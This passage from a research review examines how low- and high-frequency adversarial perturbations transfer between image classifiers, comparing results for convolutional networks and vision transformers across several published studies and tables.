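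where $q$ is the fraction of high-frequency weights that have the same sign on both models. If the signs match only by chance, $q$ is 0.5 and the rise is $0.45r$, so the smooth perturbation transfers much better. The advantage disappears once $q$ reaches about 0.65. Sharma and colleagues likewise conclude that undefended networks share vulnerabilities beyond the low frequencies.

But this much overlap would also help noisy fooling images transfer. With $q$ at 0.65, about a quarter of the gradient-ascent images that score 10 on model A would pass model B's threshold of 5, whereas Wu and Fu's unrestricted images transferred at only 1% or 2%. Overlap alone therefore doesn't reconcile the two experiments. Some of the difference is probably because Wu and Fu measured targeted transfer, while this comparison is non-targeted.

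The low-frequency attack also failed to transfer a chosen label to the defended networks, even with the limit doubled to 32/255. Smoothness alone doesn't make a faint perturbation transfer as Wu and Fu's smooth images did.

Applying the same pixel limit to both kinds of perturbation also favours low frequencies, because smooth changes are easier to see. Sharma and colleagues found that perturbations built from the lowest 128 by 128 patterns, or fewer, were visible at 16/255, although the subject of the photograph was still clear. Unrestricted perturbations were imperceptible even at 32/255. Making both kinds equally hard to see would require a stricter limit for the smooth ones, which would reduce their advantage against defended networks.

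The advantage disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are only 32 pixels wide. Sharma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network there with perturbations made on another network of the same architecture:

| Lowest patterns kept | Source with adversarial training | Source with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (all) | 38.1% | 14.4% |
| 16 × 16 | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 25.4% | 14.4% |
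| 4 × 4 | 20.0% | 14.0% |

Restricting the frequencies only reduced success. The right-hand column says almost nothing about transfer, because the test network already mislabels 12.9% of unaltered photographs.

### Why an easier search need not mean better transfer

Low frequencies also make it easier to attack a network whose gradients the attacker can't see. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018), Guo, Frank and Weinberger modified two attacks that repeatedly query a network and use its outputs to adjust an image. Restricting the attacks' random changes to low frequencies reduced the median number of queries to a ResNet-50 from 4,020 to 1,128 for a non-targeted attack, and from 22,389 to 12,444 for a targeted one.

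The savings arise because random smooth changes are more likely to alter the label than random noise of the same length. Guo and colleagues found that the success rate was highest when they kept the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction (1/64 of all patterns) and lowest when the noise used the full spectrum.

They also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack within these restricted bands:

| Share of frequencies kept in each direction | Dimensions | Mean squared change | Success |
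|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 0.000028 | 100% |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 0.000069 | 100% |
| 1/16 | 588 | 0.000161 | 95.5% |
| 1/32 | 147 | 0.000156 | 56.0% |

With 1/64 of the dimensions, the mean squared change was 2.5 times as large, so the perturbations were about 1.6 times as long. A linear network equally sensitive to every pattern would have needed perturbations eight times as long. ResNet-50 is therefore much more sensitive to low frequencies than it would be if its sensitivity were spread evenly, which agrees with the small low-frequency margins that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured.

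But this is a property of one network. Suppose that a tenth of smooth directions fool network A and an unrelated tenth fool network B. A search on A succeeds after about ten attempts, but only one in ten of the directions it finds also fools B. Now suppose that only one noise direction in a thousand fools A, but half of those also fool B. The search takes 100 times as long, but the directions it finds transfer five times as often.

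The non-targeted attack also keeps shrinking the perturbation as long as the attacked network mislabels the image. Its final images therefore tend to lie close to that network's decision boundary, so they are as fragile as other minimal perturbations. Guo and colleagues measured success only on the systems they queried, including Google's commercial image-labelling service, so their results don't show whether a final image would fool a second network.

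Results from a later query-based attack suggest that low-frequency perturbations are the most effective, but that adding some higher frequencies helps. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, divided images into eight bands using wavelets, which are short, localised wave patterns. The lowest band alone gave a success rate of 95.5%, compared with 63.7% and 82.2% for two higher bands, and all three together reached 99.5%. These figures match the paper's results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

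Zhang and colleagues chose the two higher bands because they believed that ordinary attacks concentrate their perturbations there. They measured the cosine similarity between the original and attacked photographs in each band, where 1 means no change in direction. It averaged 0.9996 in the lowest band and 0.647 in one of the higher ones. But photographs have far more power at low frequencies, so the same perturbation changes the similarity much less there. A perturbation equally strong in both bands, and at right angles to the photograph's content in each, would give these two values if the photograph's amplitude were about 42 times greater in the lowest band. The measure therefore doesn't show that the perturbation is concentrated at higher frequencies. In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues place most perturbations in the high-frequency parts of low bands, but in the conclusion they place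 them in the low-frequency parts of high bands.

### Transfer attacks that use high frequencies

Several attacks transfer well while relying partly on fine detail. The clearest targeted example is LFAA, the 2023 attack by Wang and colleagues, which despite its name ("Low-Frequency Adversarial Attack") puts much of the target's information into high frequencies. With a generator trained on ResNet-50 and a limit of 16/255, it reached these targeted transfer rates:

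| Test network | LFAA | Best earlier generator | Basic gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 80.1% | 55.2% | 0.4% |
| VGG19 with batch normalisation | 66.6% | 36.2% | 0.2% |
| Inception-v3 | 38.9% | 29.9% | 0.1% |
| Inception-v4 | 33.8% | 24.3% | 0.1% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 15.2% | 11.5% | 0.1% |

These results show that a targeted perturbation can transfer without being purely low-frequency. They don't show that high frequencies caused the improvement, because the generator also distorts the low frequencies, and no version of it worked with only one band. The basic attack produces noise without recognisable content, whereas the generators produce repeated structures that resemble the target class, so content may matter more than frequency.

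A simpler test by Wang and colleagues supports this reading. They replaced the high frequencies of 1,000 photographs with those of a photograph of a dog, a bull mastiff. Depending on the network, classifiers labelled 0.3% to 6.1% of the altered photographs "bull mastiff". This exceeds the chance rate of 0.1% but is far below LFAA's rates, so real high-frequency detail from a photograph of the target is usually not enough to produce the target's label. The networks mislabelled 21% to 42% of the altered photographs, but similar networks mislabel a fifth or more of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

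High frequencies can also help an attack find features that several networks share. The attack in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Luo, Ge and Wang, 2025) makes altered copies of a photograph to estimate which of the source model's internal features matter most, then searches for a perturbation that disrupts those features. Adding noise to the copies' high frequencies improved the estimate and raised transfer to seven other networks, and disturbing a wider range of frequencies raised transfer more.

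The final version replaces some blocks of each copy with blocks from other photographs, then mixes the copy's spectrum with a rotated version of itself. Starting from Inception-v3, it fooled four undefended convolutional networks at rates of 78.2% to 87.2%, compared with 75.7% to 84.1% for the best earlier attack on them. On Inception-v4, the rate was 78.9% with spectrum mixing alone, 69.7% with block replacement alone, and 86.5% with both. Spectrum mixing also disturbs low frequencies, and Luo and colleagues did not restrict the perturbation to any frequency band. Their results suggest that networks share some features that involve fine detail, but do not suggest that high-frequency perturbations transfer better.

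*Season* (Wang, Gao and Xu, 2026) tries to use both kinds of frequency more directly. Its method splits each gradient into a smooth part and a fine part, then shifts some of the fine changes towards the background and keeps them at right angles to the smooth changes. Adding the method to eight existing non-targeted attacks on ResNet-50 raised average transfer by 1 to 16 percentage points, with a mean of 6.6.

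A second test of the method covered five source models but only two of the eight attacks, and the changes ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 3.6. The method takes a full step for each part of the gradient, while an ordinary attack takes one step in total. Its perturbations may therefore be larger, though still within the allowed limit, so some of the gain may come from their size rather than their frequencies.

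### Convolutional networks and transformers

The useful frequencies differ between convolutional networks and vision transformers. In *Season*, Wang and colleagues report that the gradients of a ResNet-50 had 1.75 times as much energy at high frequencies as at low ones, while the ratio for the transformer ViT-B/16 was 0.88. Ortega Caro and colleagues found the same difference in finished perturbations.

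Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined which frequencies in an adversarial example cause misclassification in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*. They attacked a network, removed all frequencies above a cut-off from the adversarial examples, and measured the same network's accuracy on the filtered images. They then raised the cut-off step by step and compared the results with those for unaltered photographs passed through the same filter.

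On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks treated heavily blurred adversarial examples almost exactly like blurred photographs. As more detail returned, accuracy on the adversarial examples rose to about 40%, because the subjects became clearer, and then fell to zero as the attack took effect. With transformers, the adversarial examples already reduced accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points at low frequencies. Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks on convolutional networks depend on middle and high frequencies, while attacks on transformers depend on low and middle ones. They found similar patterns on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet and with four attack methods.

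This can be compatible with Guo and colleagues' finding that low-frequency attacks on a convolutional network succeed every time, because the two experiments measure different things. Chen and colleagues filtered perturbations from attacks that could use any frequency. Such attacks often use high frequencies when those produce a wrong label with the smallest change, even if a somewhat larger low-frequency change would also work. Filtering therefore shows which frequencies an attack relied on, but not whether a low-frequency attack would have succeeded. Guo and colleagues tested that by restricting the search to low frequencies.

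Chen and colleagues also found that after adversarial training, more of the damage to convolutional networks came from low- and middle-frequency perturbations. This fits Sharma and colleagues' view that such training leaves networks vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations. These filtering tests ran each attack on the same network used to generate it, so they don't measure transfer.

*Season* does include a comparison that bears on transfer between architectures. One of the existing attacks that Wang and colleagues tested smooths its gradients with a blur, and they argue that this suppresses useful high frequencies. These are its transfer rates from ResNet-50 next to those of a common attack that doesn't smooth its gradients:

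| Test network | Type | Without smoothing | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 90.4% | 75.2% |
| VGG-19 | Convolutional | 77.4% | 64.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 45.7% | 31.6% |
| MLP-Mixer | Neither | 37.2% | 34.4% |

The attack with smoothing did much worse on the convolutional networks but equally well on ViT-B/16. If smoothing explains the difference, high frequencies help perturbations transfer between convolutional networks but add little when the test model is ViT-B/16. Swin-T is also a transformer, but its results were more like those of the convolutional networks, perhaps because its layers, like convolutions, compare only nearby parts of the image. The two attacks may differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

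Low frequencies may therefore have a larger advantage when the test model is a transformer, which would help explain why Shaar and colleagues' mostly low-frequency attack did well on transformers. But the networks Wu and Fu name are all convolutional, and fine detail seems to help small perturbations transfer between convolutional networks. This makes the almost complete failure of Wu and Fu's noise images harder to explain by frequency alone.

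### Different meanings of "low"

The experiments disagree partly because they use different cutoffs between low and high frequencies. One can compare the cutoffs by the width of the finest stripes that still count as low-frequency. A cosine pattern with index $k$ in an image $d$ pixels wide repeats every $2d/k$ pixels. For methods that separate the frequencies with a blur, the table gives the stripe width at which the blur halves the contrast.

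| Experiment | Finest low-frequency stripes, in pixels per repeat |
|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 19, 9, 5 or 2, depending on the setting |
| Guo and colleagues, non-targeted | 64, 32, 16 or 8, chosen for each photograph |
| Guo and colleagues, targeted | 4 |
| LFAA, by Wang and colleagues | About 21 |
| *Season*, by Wang and colleagues | About 5 |

A texture that repeats every 10 pixels is high-frequency in LFAA but low-frequency in *Season* and in three of Sharma and colleagues' four settings. Some of the target-class texture in LFAA's perturbations could therefore count as low-frequency elsewhere, so LFAA's success needn't contradict Sharma and colleagues' results. The choice of cutoff also affects LFAA's own results. When Wang and colleagues varied the blur, a much stronger one reduced transfer from DenseNet-121 to VGG19 and Inception-v3, while a weaker one reduced transfer to ResNet-50.

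Resolution causes a similar problem, because findings from CIFAR-10, including Bernhard and colleagues' result that smooth perturbations transferred less well, may not apply to larger photographs. A CIFAR-10 photograph is 32 pixels wide, so the finest stripes it can contain have 16 cycles per picture. The narrowest low band in Sharma and colleagues' ImageNet experiments also extended to about 16 cycles per picture, so by that measure every perturbation of a CIFAR-10 photograph is low-frequency. Measured in pixels, however, CIFAR-10 images can contain stripes as fine as any in ImageNet.

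The limit on perturbation size probably matters too, as Bernhard and colleagues' account of robust features implies. Researchers could test this by making targeted perturbations in low and high frequency bands of equal size, then raising the limit in steps until nothing of the photograph remains. If low-frequency perturbations transferred better between undefended networks only at the larger limits, the results of Sharma and colleagues and of Wu and Fu could both be correct.

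Even a consistent cutoff between low and high frequencies would not capture a pattern's position or direction. Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, question whether attacks should rely on fixed frequency bands. They describe perturbations with Gabor patterns, short waves that each have a position, a frequency and, in images, a direction. They report that attacks built this way transfer better than the pixel-based and frequency-based attacks they compared them with, and attribute this to sensitivities that different architectures share. If they are right, sorting perturbations by frequency alone could hide the property that makes some of them transfer.
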